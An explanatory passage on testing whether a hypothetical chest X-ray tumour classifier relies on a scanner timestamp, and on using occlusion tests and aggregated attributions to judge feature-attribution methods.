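Suppose the tumour classifier reads chest X-rays and a hospital is deciding whether to install it. A radiologist suspects that the timestamp on the X-rays changes the classifier's diagnoses. The staff can test this without an attribution. They know where the scanner prints the timestamp, so they can remove it and check whether the diagnoses change.

They select 200 scans that the classifier labels as tumours, cover each timestamp with pixels from the surrounding background, and run the classifier again. As a control, they cover an area of the same size in another corner. They also paste timestamps onto scans that don't have them. Before starting, they agree on how many changed diagnoses would stop the installation.

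For the scan used throughout, covering the timestamp lowers the score to 0.3, below the 0.5 needed for a tumour diagnosis, while covering the background changes nothing. Blurring the timestamp would not have changed the diagnosis. To avoid leaving timestamps readable, the staff can ask someone who hasn't seen the originals to try to read the covered ones.

A negative result would need one more check. If the scanner also prints a hospital code, the classifier might use either mark, so covering only one would have no effect. The staff should cover each mark alone and both together.

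The hospital can now use the result to check attributions for this scan. Attribution B predicted the fall correctly, and A greatly understated it. The staff measured the timestamp's effect, so they know it is relevant to the model and can fairly mark A down here for giving it a low score.

### When nobody suspects an artefact

The hospital's task is harder if nobody has thought of the timestamp. The claim is then that the planned checks would reveal any reliance by the classifier on something outside the lungs. Radiologists can outline the lungs, but they don't know what the classifier uses.

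The outline is still useful if the staff use it to decide what to remove, rather than treating it as the correct attribution. They blank out the lungs and run the classifier on what is left. The timestamp and background alone score 0.5, so the classifier still reports a tumour when no lung is visible. The staff should do the same with scans of healthy patients. If those also score 0.5, the classifier may be reacting to the blank area. If they score close to 0, something outside the lungs probably distinguishes the two groups. This check could reveal the problem before anyone had thought of timestamps, but it would miss an artefact inside the lungs, such as a difference in exposure between two scanners.

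Attributions can help find the cause. If the hospital has the training data, it can first do a dry run with inserted marks of several sizes and in several places to learn which kinds the attribution method detects. It should also run removal tests on the actual classifier, with a random ranking as a control and at least two replacement values chosen in advance. If the staff choose zeros and blurring, the two deletion tests will disagree about A and B. They should report both results and look at the blurred scans, where the timestamp is still readable.

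The staff can then add up the attributions over hundreds of scans and look for places that keep scoring highly. Saifullah and colleagues did something similar with words, counting which ones appeared most often in the top 1% of attributions for each class of document. In one collection from the tobacco industry, "Tobacco" and "Cigarette" recurred in several classes where they had no obvious relevance. The researchers suggest that the model may rely on quirks of the collection, but they didn't remove the words to check. Common words can appear often in such lists simply because they are common, so the counts need to be compared with how often each word occurs in the documents.

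With attributions like B, the total would show a bright spot in the corner where the scanner prints the timestamp, and the staff could then test whether the classifier uses the timestamp by covering it, as before. The corner would stay faint with attributions like A. If none of the checks finds anything, the hospital should report which inserted marks the dry run detected and which it missed, because the classifier could still be using a mark of a kind the method missed.
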